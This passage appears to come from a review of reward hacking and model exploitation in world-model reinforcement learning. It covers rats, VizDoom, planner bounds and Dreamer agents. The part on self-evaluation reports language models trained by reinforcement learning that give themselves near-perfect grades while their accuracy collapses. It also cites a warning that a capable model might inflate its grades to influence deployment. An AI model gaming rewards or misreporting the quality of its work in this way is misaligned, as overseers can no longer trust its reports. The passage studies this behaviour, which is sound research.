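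Another commenter compared the rats to a person choosing dinner. The person imagines several dishes and notices which is most appealing, but the imagining seems to provide information about reward without being rewarding itself. Others suggested that the rats had stored the lever as "salty" instead of "bad", and that an inborn system for food then determined how they responded to it. Byrnes largely agreed, but said this did not explain how the inborn system could access what the animal had learned.

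The rats may also have had more relevant experience than the experimenters assumed. Byrnes notes that the rats were probably a little short of salt at times while growing up, and that some of their feed probably tasted slightly salty. Their value function might have generalised from those episodes. Byrnes considers this explanation less likely than the inborn rule, but worth testing.

Byrnes has also withdrawn an argument from the 2020 post that treated nibbling the lever as part of a plan to get salt. In a later list of corrections, Byrnes points out that nibbling was useless because the lever never controlled the salt water. The rats may have become excited and acted on whatever had their attention.

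The experiment is good evidence that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted, and that their bodily state immediately changed how much they valued it. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting score reaches the brain's learning system as reward. An animal has no reason to daydream if the score only informs a choice, as in the dinner example, but if the score is a reward, something has to stop the animal from collecting it repeatedly by daydreaming.

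### Why such an agent does not just daydream

Under a rule that rewarded every moment spent thinking about salt, a salt-starved rat could get more reward by sitting still and picturing salt than by looking for it. After commenters objected that the mere idea of salt could not be rewarding in this way, Byrnes changed the rule so that reward depends on the change in how strongly the animal expects the taste. The animal gets a reward for taking up the idea, a further reward for turning it into a definite plan, and a penalty for dropping it.

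Suppose that imagining a meal raises an expectation signal from 0 to 5, and that stopping lowers it to 0 again. Learning depends on the *prediction error*,

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

which is the reward just received, plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. (Discounting is left out for now.) If every value starts at 0, the errors in an idle daydream are as follows.

| Event | Reward | Error at first | Error after learning |
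|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to imagine a meal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It starts, and the signal rises from 0 to 5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| It stops, and the signal falls from 5 to 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Imagining a meal brings a reward of +5 at the start and −5 later, so the rewards add up to zero even before the agent learns to predict them. With practice, the state of imagining a meal with no food in prospect acquires a value of −5, because the −5 reward is still to come. Starting to imagine then produces a prediction error of 5 − 5 − 0 = 0. An agent that goes on to eat gets the same +5 and −5, plus the reward of the meal.

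This also reconciles Byrnes's account with the dinner example. As one commenter observed, an agent can learn how good a meal would be from the size of the first reward, even though it loses that reward when it stops imagining it.

The rewards cancel only if the agent eventually stops daydreaming. An agent that never stops, or whose episode ends mid-daydream, keeps the +5. It can gain this only once, because the total reward can't exceed the overall rise in the signal.

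Discounting lets an agent gain by delaying the end of a daydream. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gains 5 at the start and stops after ten steps loses only 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74, for a net gain of 3.26. Changing the reward at each step to γ times the new signal, minus the old one, prevents this. The agent then gets 4.5 for starting the daydream and loses 0.5 for each step it continues. Even if the daydream never ends, the discounted losses add up to 4.5, which cancels the gain exactly.

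An agent that gives less weight to negative errors is much more vulnerable. If falls in the signal count for only half as much as rises, each cycle of starting and stopping yields a net gain of 2.5, and a hundred cycles yield 250. Changing the discounting cannot fix this.

An agent could also avoid the negative error by keeping a false belief. In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of someone who imagines that cash has appeared in their wallet and then avoids looking inside. The main protection against this is that the model must also predict sensory input. People cannot make themselves expect something that experience has repeatedly contradicted, though they can delay checking.

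The predictors that take thoughts as input keep learning as well. Vividly imagining a salty cracker makes a person salivate a little. If no cracker follows, the error trains the predictor to respond less next time. Byrnes compares this to a contest between two learners, and says the learner that produces the imagined scenes might win.

It's uncertain how much of this possible design the brain uses. Byrnes now thinks that rewarding changes in expectation is right for some situations but probably doesn't explain the salt experiment. In the 2020 post, Byrnes also suggested that AI designers might copy the arrangement by using an automated tool to interpret an AI's internal activity and reward the AI for "thinking about the right things", but was unsure whether this was a good idea. An AI trained this way might learn thoughts that the tool rewards but that don't lead to the intended behaviour.

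### People who follow paths they have imagined

Humans give imagined rewards too much weight in at least one setting. In *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman, Zhou and Kommers (2017) ran experiments in which people made sequences of decisions and sometimes imagined following a path before choosing. Imagining a path made people more likely to take it, even when another was better. The bias was related to how optimistic they were about the rewards along that path.

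A reinforcement learning model that adds a bonus to imagined rewards reproduced the effect. For example, if one path gives a reward of 4 and another gives 5, a bonus of 2 makes the first seem worth 6, and the person chooses it. Giving participants feedback greatly weakened the bias.

The participants used imagination to estimate what a path was worth and overestimated it, which isn't quite the same as daydreaming for reward. Feedback reduced the error, much as real experience corrects the cleaning robot's mistake about spinning, so imagination seems to do the most harm when nothing corrects the estimates.

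### Language models that set their own reward

Byrnes's 2020 post also considered a simpler way for the brain to read thoughts, in which the cortex reports them itself. The cortex has an output line for salt and earns reward for signalling on it whenever the tongue tastes salt. The hope is that it will then use the same line when it imagines salt. But the cortex could also learn to signal whenever the body is short of salt, whatever it is thinking about, because signalling earns reward. Byrnes dropped the idea for this reason, though he later decided that the objection was weaker than he had thought.

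*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* puts two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in a similar position. The models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised a news article in one sentence. An external score measured their accuracy. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

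The experimenters trained the models by reinforcement learning for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and the external score was its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score was still the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

A short proof in the paper shows that if one action always gives the maximum reward of 1 and is always available, while honest work gives at most 0.8, the agent maximizes its reward by always taking that action. Whatever the agent does now, it can still get 1 at every later step, so only the present reward matters, and that action's reward is higher by at least 0.2. In the selfgrade condition, awarding oneself a 1 is such an action.

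The models behaved much as the proof predicts. On summaries, Llama's reward under selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under selfgrade, grade inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

The inflation figure for summaries probably overstates how dishonest the grades were. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a ROUGE score far below 1, so a model that sincerely gave it a high grade would appear to be inflating. The comparison with the honest condition is more informative because the prompts were identical and only the source of the reward differed. In the honest condition, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.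 Taking the grade out of the reward therefore removed much of the inflation on summaries but left considerable overconfidence.

Some overconfidence is unsurprising, because the honest condition did not reward accurate grading. A good answer earned the same reward whether the model graded it 0.2 or 1. Separating the grade from the reward removes the incentive to inflate the grade, but getting accurate grades would also require rewarding the model for matching the external score.

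When a model grades itself, a correct answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as a wrong answer with a grade of 1, so training stops favouring correct answers but doesn't directly favour wrong ones. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, perhaps because the updates that raised its grades also changed its answers in ways unrelated to quality. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper suggests that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward, but good work added nothing to the reward in this set-up, so Mistral more likely kept an ability it already had.

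Unlike the cleaning robot, which cannot set its own predicted scores, a self-grading language model can give itself any grade. In the experiment, reinforcement learning taught even small models to exploit this within a few hundred rounds. The experiment tested only easy tasks and an obvious way to cheat, so it provides little evidence about subtler forms of self-assessment. The paper also warns that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades because it expects them to affect whether people trust or deploy it.

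## How optimisation finds the errors in a learned model

An agent that cannot set its own scores can still get a false one if it searches through enough imagined behaviour and its world model is wrong about some of it. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports that this happened to an agent for the video game VizDoom. The phrase "model exploitation" became common only after that work, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces this use of "exploit" to control research from 1996.

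### The fireballs that never formed

In the game, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

The agent consists of three neural networks. A vision network compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A memory network takes those numbers and the agent's action, and predicts the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player has just died. The third network, the controller, picks the action. It has only 1,088 parameters, while the other two have about 6.1 million between them.

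The vision and memory networks first learned from 10,000 recorded games played by a random player. The controller then trained entirely on the memory network's predictions and did not play the real game until the final test. During training, an evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time, each in 16 imagined games, and used their scores to generate the next 64.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some imagined games. If a fireball started to form, the controller made it vanish by moving in a way that doesn't work in the real game.

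Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller sees the memory network's hidden state as well as the current frame, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. Of the controller's 1,088 parameters, 1,024 apply to the hidden state and only 64 to the frame. The controller can't write to the hidden state directly, but its actions feed into the next prediction, so evolution can favour movements that push the hidden state to where no fireballs appear. The same access was useful in a car-racing task, where the controller trained on the real game and its average score rose from 632 to 906 with the hidden state added.

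The rule for dying could also be exploited. The imagined player dies only when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%, because Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than sampling deaths at random from that probability. A controller that kept the predicted risk at 40% per step would therefore never die in imagination, but if the prediction were right, it would last about two and a half steps on average in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report a controller that did this.

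To make cheating harder, they adjusted the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
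| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

At a temperature of 0.10, the memory network is almost deterministic. It never jumps from "no fireball" to "fireball", so the monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a nearly perfect score, so evolution has almost no differences in score to select on. The controller did not need to find a flaw, so the largest gap in the table involves very little exploitation. The controller's real score is slightly below that of random play, but individual games vary so much that the difference could be chance.

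At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs move less predictably than in the real game, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The randomness probably stops the controller from cheating by steering the model's hidden state precisely. The controller has to learn to dodge, and the real game is then easier than its training. At 1.30, the imagined game is so hard that the controller learns less. Its average score falls to 753, but its scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556.

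The imagined score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone looking only at that column would choose a temperature of 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber needed real games to find that 1.15 was better.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning. They class it as a flaw in the environment, not in the reward. Rewarding survival was sensible, but the model's blind spots had become "new laws of physics" for the controller.

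### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An agent can find errors just by choosing the best of many predictions, even without access to a hidden state. Suppose the cleaning robot imagines N equally good plans, and each predicted return has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The robot picks the plan with the highest predicted return. On average, that prediction is too high by about 1.5 points if N is 10, 2.5 if N is 100, and 3.2 if N is 1,000.

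This effect is called the winner's curse in economics and the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. The first name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the effect can occur in a policy even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

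Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a version for planners that use world models. Write J(a) for the real return of plan a, and e(a) for its predicted return minus its real return. Let a* be the plan that is really best and â the one the planner chooses. Since â has the highest predicted return,

J(â) + e(â) ≥ J(a*) + e(a*)

and therefore

e(â) ≥ J(a*) − J(â) + e(a*).

If the model is right on average about each plan, the last term averages zero. On average, the planner then overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. Rearranging the inequality shows that this loss is at most e(â) − e(a*). Only the errors on those two plans matter, so the planner can choose a plan much worse than the best one even when the model is accurate about almost everything.

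Overestimation does no harm if the plans are equally good, but it leads to bad choices when worse plans have larger errors. Suppose the robot considers 100 familiar plans, each worth 1.0, with errors of standard deviation 0.1. It also considers 100 unfamiliar plans, each worth 0.5, with errors of standard deviation 0.5. The best-looking familiar plan has a predicted return of about 1.25, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 1.75. The robot nearly always chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets half the return it could have had. If it considered only one plan of each kind, it would choose the familiar one about 84% of the time.

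Real plans have correlated errors. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The self-driving planner that Qu and colleagues built scores about 2,600 plans per second, but many are small variations on one another, so it has fewer chances to go wrong than it would if their errors were independent.

A controller's imagined score can also be too high because of either luck or a flaw in the model. At a temperature of 1.15, the length of an imagined VizDoom game has a standard deviation of 546 steps, so the average of 16 games has a standard deviation of about 137. If all 64 controllers in a batch were equally good, the one with the highest average would seem about 320 steps better than it was. Ha and Schmidhuber reran their best controllers over 1,024 imagined games, which removes most of this luck.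 But rerunning cannot expose a fireball trick, because the model makes the same mistake every time.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured what happens when a planner searches harder with a faulty evaluator. The simulated robots usually compared 256 plans at each step, starting from variations on a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. In the main experiments the planner had the true simulator, so only the evaluator could be wrong. The evaluator learned to score behaviour from judgements about which of two clips was better. A gentle search averaged over many plans, while a hard search put nearly all its weight on the top-scoring ones.

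On a running task, harder search against an evaluator trained on crowd-sourced judgements cut the true return from 480 to 262. When the true reward replaced the learned evaluator, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980. On a drawer-opening task with 300 human-labelled pairs, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and the harder searches never did. Yet the learned evaluators agreed with 75% to 97% of the judgements held back for testing. Training on 2,000 synthetic labels instead made harder search beneficial on the drawer task, but harder search still cut the return from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task.

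Bakshi and Bose prove that searching harder raises the average true return of the plans the search favours, as long as predicted and true returns are positively correlated among those plans. If the correlation turns negative, further search lowers the average true return. An evaluator can be accurate over the full range of behaviour and still lack this positive correlation among the few plans it ranks highest.

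A stronger optimiser doesn't always find more errors, however. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample plans at random. All of them overestimated their results by similar amounts, about 2 points at a planning horizon of 10 steps and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. Some overestimation was expected with any planner, because the value function had been fitted towards the optimistic end of the data.

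### How errors build up along a plan

Errors also accumulate within a single plan, because an early mistake can put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the total damage. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let β be the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and δ the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. For any policy, the imagined and real returns differ by at most

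β/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, but the effect of errors in predicted states grows with its square, because a wrongly predicted state can make all later reward predictions wrong.

This bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and no reward errors, it allows a difference of 198, though no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof charges for a fresh error of δ at each step, even after the model has nothing left to get wrong. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. With an error of 1% per step, this share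 is still at least 37% after 100 steps. Their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − β)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which gives 66 in the example instead of 198. They also prove that it is the best possible bound, by constructing a case that reaches it.

For example, a robot might earn 1 per step while it is running, but have a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck under the sofa for good. Its model leaves out the sofa and is otherwise perfect. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the imagined return is 100 and the real return is about 50.

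The loss can be larger still when the robot uses the model to choose a policy. The model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one, so Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss is twice the bound for a single policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 99.5, barely below the maximum possible loss of 100.

One response is to plan less far ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes tests of this in small random environments, following earlier work by Nan Jiang and colleagues. The models learned from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. An intermediate planning horizon worked best, and the best horizon lengthened with more data. Designers also use short imagined trajectories, ensembles of models and pessimistic predictions.

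### Why nearly every imperfect model misranks something

A model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that few imperfect models avoid this.

The main theorem shows that a model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless the model or the real environment is trivial, or the two are equivalent. A set of policies is *open* if you can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, without leaving the set. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same return, as the VizDoom model nearly did at a temperature of 0.10. An *equivalent* model ranks every pair of policies correctly, even if its predicted returns are wrong. Value equivalence, which MuZero-style agents aim for, is stricter because the values themselves must be right.

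Suppose a policy has two parameters, A and B. In reality, raising A by one unit increases the return by 2, and raising B by one unit increases it by 1. In the model, A increases it by 1 and B by 2. If A goes up slightly and B goes down by the same amount, the real return rises by 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of change, and the imagined return falls by 2 − 1 = 1. The new policy is better than the old one in reality but worse in the model, so the two policies form an exploitable pair.

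Such a pair exists wherever the two gradients, the directions of steepest increase, differ. It can be ruled out only if the gradients agree at every policy in the open subset. The paper proves that the model must then be equivalent to reality on the whole set. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and two such functions that match in one region must match everywhere.

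Considering only good policies does not help, because for any fixed margin, however small, the set of policies whose return is within that margin of the best contains an open subset. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that it is large. In the two-knob example, training on imagined returns would turn A up by 1 for every 2 it turned B up. This raises the real return by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so training in the exploitable model improves the real policy. A small step up the imagined gradient raises the real return whenever the angle between the imagined and real gradients is below 90 degrees, and here it is about 37. Training starts to lower the real return if it reaches policies where the angle is above 90 degrees. This limit on the angle resembles Bakshi and Bose's condition that predicted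 and true returns must correlate among the plans the search currently favours.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open subset of the space of all policies. A policy network with few parameters can represent only a lower-dimensional set of policies, which contains no open subset. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the VizDoom controller, although that controller did exploit its model.

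An inaccurate model can sometimes rank a narrow set of policies correctly. One example in the paper has three states and two actions, and the policies differ only in how often they take the first action. The model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% uniform randomness. This misplaces up to 14% of the probability, but the model still ranks all of these policies correctly.

### Where the theory differs from that of reward hacking

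Skalse and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem about reward functions. They call a stand-in reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, a stand-in is unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to world models. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The proof relies on the return being linear in the rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles the return. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing them changes how often the policy visits each pair. If the robot's model sends it through the wrong door, the error affects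 every room it visits afterwards. The gradient argument does not need linearity, so it covers both rewards and models, and gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

The two theories differ more on finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list, apart from a degenerate case that the later paper identifies, every reward function has an unhackable stand-in that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such general guarantee for world models.

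The paper's counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because no model can mislead the robot in it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for sweeping in the kitchen and 1 for vacuuming in the hall. Whatever a model predicts about which room comes next, a policy that always does the right job earns 1 at every step, one that always does the wrong job earns nothing, and one that always sweeps falls in between. The policies therefore rank in the same order under every model, so all models are equivalent and none counts as imperfect but safe.

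When an agent is choosing among only a few policies, large differences between their real returns give some protection against the model's errors. If two policies have real returns of 10 and 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by at most 2, the model will rank them correctly.

A definition that counts any reversal treats a tiny mistake the same as a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the stand-in reward and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in breaks that correlation and leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that a correlation measure could also make the definition of model exploitation less all-or-nothing. Bakshi and Bose's comparison with an imitated policy is close to this idea, since it measures whether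 searching was worse than not searching.

### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a version of the definition that ignores small mistakes. For a tolerance ε, a model is ε-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than ε in reality but loses to it by more than ε in the model.

Such a disagreement requires a large error somewhere. If the real difference is more than ε in one direction and the imagined difference is more than ε in the other, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one of them is then more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound says how large an error can be at a given horizon, so it also says at which horizons this cannot happen. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct reward function, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

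H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends the horizon to (2 + 200)/2 = 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

That exchange rate depends on fixing the tolerance at one step's reward, which becomes a stricter limit as the horizon grows. One step's reward is 9% of the largest possible return over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same bound gives safe horizons of about 12 and 1,112 steps. The safe horizon then grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

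The formula describes the worst case, and typical models may do much better. The paper compares it with four toy models at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. Two have no reversals, although the formula allows reversals of up to 7.83 and 5.58. In the other two, found by a computer search through random models, the largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, with limits of 8.79 and 8.52. Of these two, the model with the smaller reversal has the larger prediction error, 0.81 against 0.64. The size of a model's error is a poor guide to how exploitable it is, because only some errors change the ranking of policies.

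For robots, the more serious problem is that δ ignores how far a prediction is from the real outcome. Suppose a model predicts that the robot will stop one millimetre from where it actually stops. The two positions are different states, so the model has put all its probability on the wrong state and δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is only 2 steps, even though a millimetre hardly matters for sweeping.

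### Errors in the dynamics and in the reward model

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, avoid this problem by measuring how far a predicted state is from the real one. They also separate the error into a part due to the *dynamics*, the rules by which states change, and a part due to the reward model. Let d be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one, and β again the largest reward error. For deterministic dynamics and policies, the imagined and real returns differ by at most

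β/(1 − γ) + d × γLᵣ(1 + Lₚ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL(1 + Lₚ))].

L is the most the next state can change per unit change in the current state or action, Lᵣ is the corresponding limit for the reward, and Lₚ is the most the policy's action can change per unit change in the state. The bound holds only if γL(1 + Lₚ) is below 1.

If γ = 0.9, Lᵣ = 1 and Lₚ = 0.1, each unit of reward error adds at most 10 to the difference. Each unit of dynamics error adds at most about 20 if L is 0.5, 91 if L is 0.9, and 990 if L is 1. At L = 1.02 the condition fails and there is no bound. A small error in the predicted state is therefore most dangerous where small differences grow, as when a robot nudges a ball near the top of a stairway.

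In 525 simulated tests, the bound always held, but the median difference was only about 1/65 of what it allowed. The bound is therefore a better guide to what makes errors worse than to how large they will be. Timor and colleagues also used it to derive a formula for dividing a budget between data about dynamics and rewards. With worst-case sensitivities, the formula typically overstated the best ratio of dynamics data to reward data by a factor of nearly 2,000 in one set of tests. It worked well with measured sensitivities, but measuring them may be impractical for large models.

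In a small synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward model's error about ninefold but the dynamics model's error by only about 22%. Much of the difference is probably because the reward is a single number, while the next state has many components. If other environments behave similarly, most of the error that remains when both models have plenty of data will be in the dynamics.

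The reward model can still mislead the policy if its errors are consistent. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a standard method for training policies. If random noise with a mean of zero affects each reward, the average update to the policy stays correct, and averaging over more trajectories reduces the extra variation. But more trajectories do not remove the effect of a systematic bias, which pushes the policy towards states where the bias is high.

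The result about noise assumes that each reward has an independent error. A trained reward model usually makes the same error each time it scores the same state, so most of its errors act as bias. Generating more imagined trajectories won't correct these errors, and will make the policy move more steadily towards the states the model overrates.

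## Dreamer-style agents

Dreamer agents learn their behaviour almost entirely from imagined trajectories, so errors in the world model should affect them more than most agents. In practice, they show little sign of seriously exploiting these errors as long as they keep collecting new experience. When they learn only from fixed recordings, they often overestimate their returns, and they sometimes fail at tasks that the same algorithm masters when it can collect new experience.

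### From images to an internal state

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the version behind much of the evidence. Its world model keeps an internal state with two parts. One part, h, is a memory that a recurrent network updates at each step from the previous state and action. The other, z, describes what is in view now. During real experience, an encoder network computes z from the memory and the current image. In imagination there is no image, so a dynamics predictor predicts z from the memory alone. Training moves this prediction towards the encoder's output by reducing the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

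Three more networks take this state as input. A decoder reconstructs the image, a reward predictor estimates the reward, and a continuation predictor estimates the probability that the episode continues.

The reward predictor can give false rewards in imagination because it learns from states that the encoder computed from real images, but then has to score states that the dynamics predictor produced. For example, if the cleaning robot imagines a fast spin and the predicted state looks like one with no dust, the reward predictor will give it a high score, even if it has never misjudged a real floor.

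Information missing from the state can also matter. Besides improving the guesses, training pushes the encoder towards states that are easy to guess. If this pressure were too strong, the state would lose anything hard to predict, which might include the dust. DreamerV3 gives this pressure a weight of only 0.1. It also switches off the pressure on both the encoder and the guesses whenever the KL divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training can concentrate on reproducing images and rewards.

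An error in the continuation predictor can inflate the imagined return even when every predicted reward is correct. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step but has a 10% chance at each step of falling down the stairs, which ends the episode. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, its expected return is about 9.7. If the model puts the risk at 5%, the imagined return is about 18.9. An agent could exploit the rule for dying in the imagined VizDoom game in a similar way.

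### Imagined trajectories and the λ-return

Each imagined trajectory starts from a state the encoder computed from real recordings and runs for up to 16 steps. Starting from real data prevents errors from carrying over from one imagined trajectory to the next, and the short length limits how much they can grow within one.

The value function, which Hafner and colleagues call the critic, has to account for everything after the last step. It learns from a target called the λ-return:

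Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is the predicted continuation, and vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the next state. At the end of the trajectory, R is the critic's value. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how soon the target relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of the rest. With λ = 1, it uses every predicted reward along the trajectory and uses the critic's value only at the end.

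A short horizon reduces error from the world model but makes the agent more dependent on the critic, which has errors of its own. If the reward were the same at every step, the imagined steps would account for less than 5% of the return, and the critic's estimate would account for the rest. Almost all of any error that the critic makes in every state would therefore carry over into its new training targets.

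DreamerV3 has some protection against this. Its critic trains on recorded trajectories with their real rewards as well as on imagined ones, with a weight of 0.3 for recorded trajectories and 1 for imagined ones. The targets for the recorded trajectories still include imagined returns. Another term discourages the critic from moving quickly away from its own recent average. The reward predictor and the critic start by predicting zero, because Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards and delay learning.

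### How the policy learns

The policy learns by REINFORCE, with the critic's value subtracted from the λ-return as a baseline. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too early on one behaviour.

DreamerV3 divides returns by their typical range so that the same settings work for many tasks, but only if that range is above 1. This threshold matters when rewards are rare. If all the imagined returns lie between 0 and 0.05, their differences may be only prediction error, and dividing by the range would magnify them twentyfold.

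When the agent acts, it samples from the policy without searching ahead, so only new experience can expose an action that looked good in imagination. The correction that fresh data brings is probably the strongest restraint in the algorithm, and the most recent version gave it up:

| Version | How imagined returns train the policy | Source of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | The policy follows the gradient of the return through the model | Its own practice |
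| DreamerV2 (2020) | A mixture of that gradient and REINFORCE | Its own practice |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | REINFORCE | Its own practice |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Only whether a return beat the critic's estimate counts, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour | Fixed recordings of people |

DreamerV2 also changed z from continuous numbers to a set of discrete categories, and Dreamer 4 replaced the recurrent network with a much larger transformer that predicts video.

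### Agents that keep practising

DreamerV3's results are the main reason to doubt that exploitation is severe. Using the same settings throughout, it outperformed specialised methods across eight domains and more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. These results were measured in the actual games and simulators, so scores would be low if policies routinely learned behaviour that earned reward only in imagination.

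This evidence is indirect, because a good score doesn't show what the model predicted. An agent could score 500 while its model predicted 1,000. DreamerV3 also fails at some tasks. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists an average score of 1 out of 1,000 for DreamerV3 at making a simulated humanoid run, while the best planning agent in the comparison scored 531. This failure need not involve exploitation, since the agent may never have learned to stay upright.

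Spieler and Behnke also compared predicted and actual returns directly, using the first version of Dreamer with an added planner. At each step, the planner takes five slightly different action sequences based on the policy and adjusts each one to raise its imagined return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. They tested the agent on swinging up a two-link pendulum. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the differences between predicted and actual returns were quite small.

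They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning are responsible, and warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. The result comes from only one task, but the agent's low average score on it, 147 out of 1,000, makes the result somewhat more convincing, because a policy exploiting its model would have had a low real score and a high predicted one.

Adding the planner raised the average score on all four tasks, for instance from 751 to 836 on running and from 182 to 298 on hopping. This suggests that the model did not have many exploitable errors close to the policy's usual behaviour. The planner optimises against the model a second time, after training has already done so, and with many such errors this should have lowered the real scores. Some of the gain may have another cause, because Spieler and Behnke also used the planner during training, where it could have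 collected better data.

### When imagination drifts towards the familiar

Errors are larger when imagined trajectories are longer. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Dreamer's recurrent world model on four simulated movement tasks. They used each model to generate imagined trajectories of 50 steps, about three times DreamerV3's training horizon, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the results.

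They also trained an ensemble of five extra networks to predict the next internal state. If the five disagree, the model probably had little relevant training data, so designers often treat disagreement as a warning. Here the warning soon stopped working. Disagreement was high at first on trajectories that started in unfamiliar states, but it quickly fell to the level of those that started in familiar states, where it stayed low throughout. Meanwhile, the error in the predicted body position kept growing on both kinds of trajectory.

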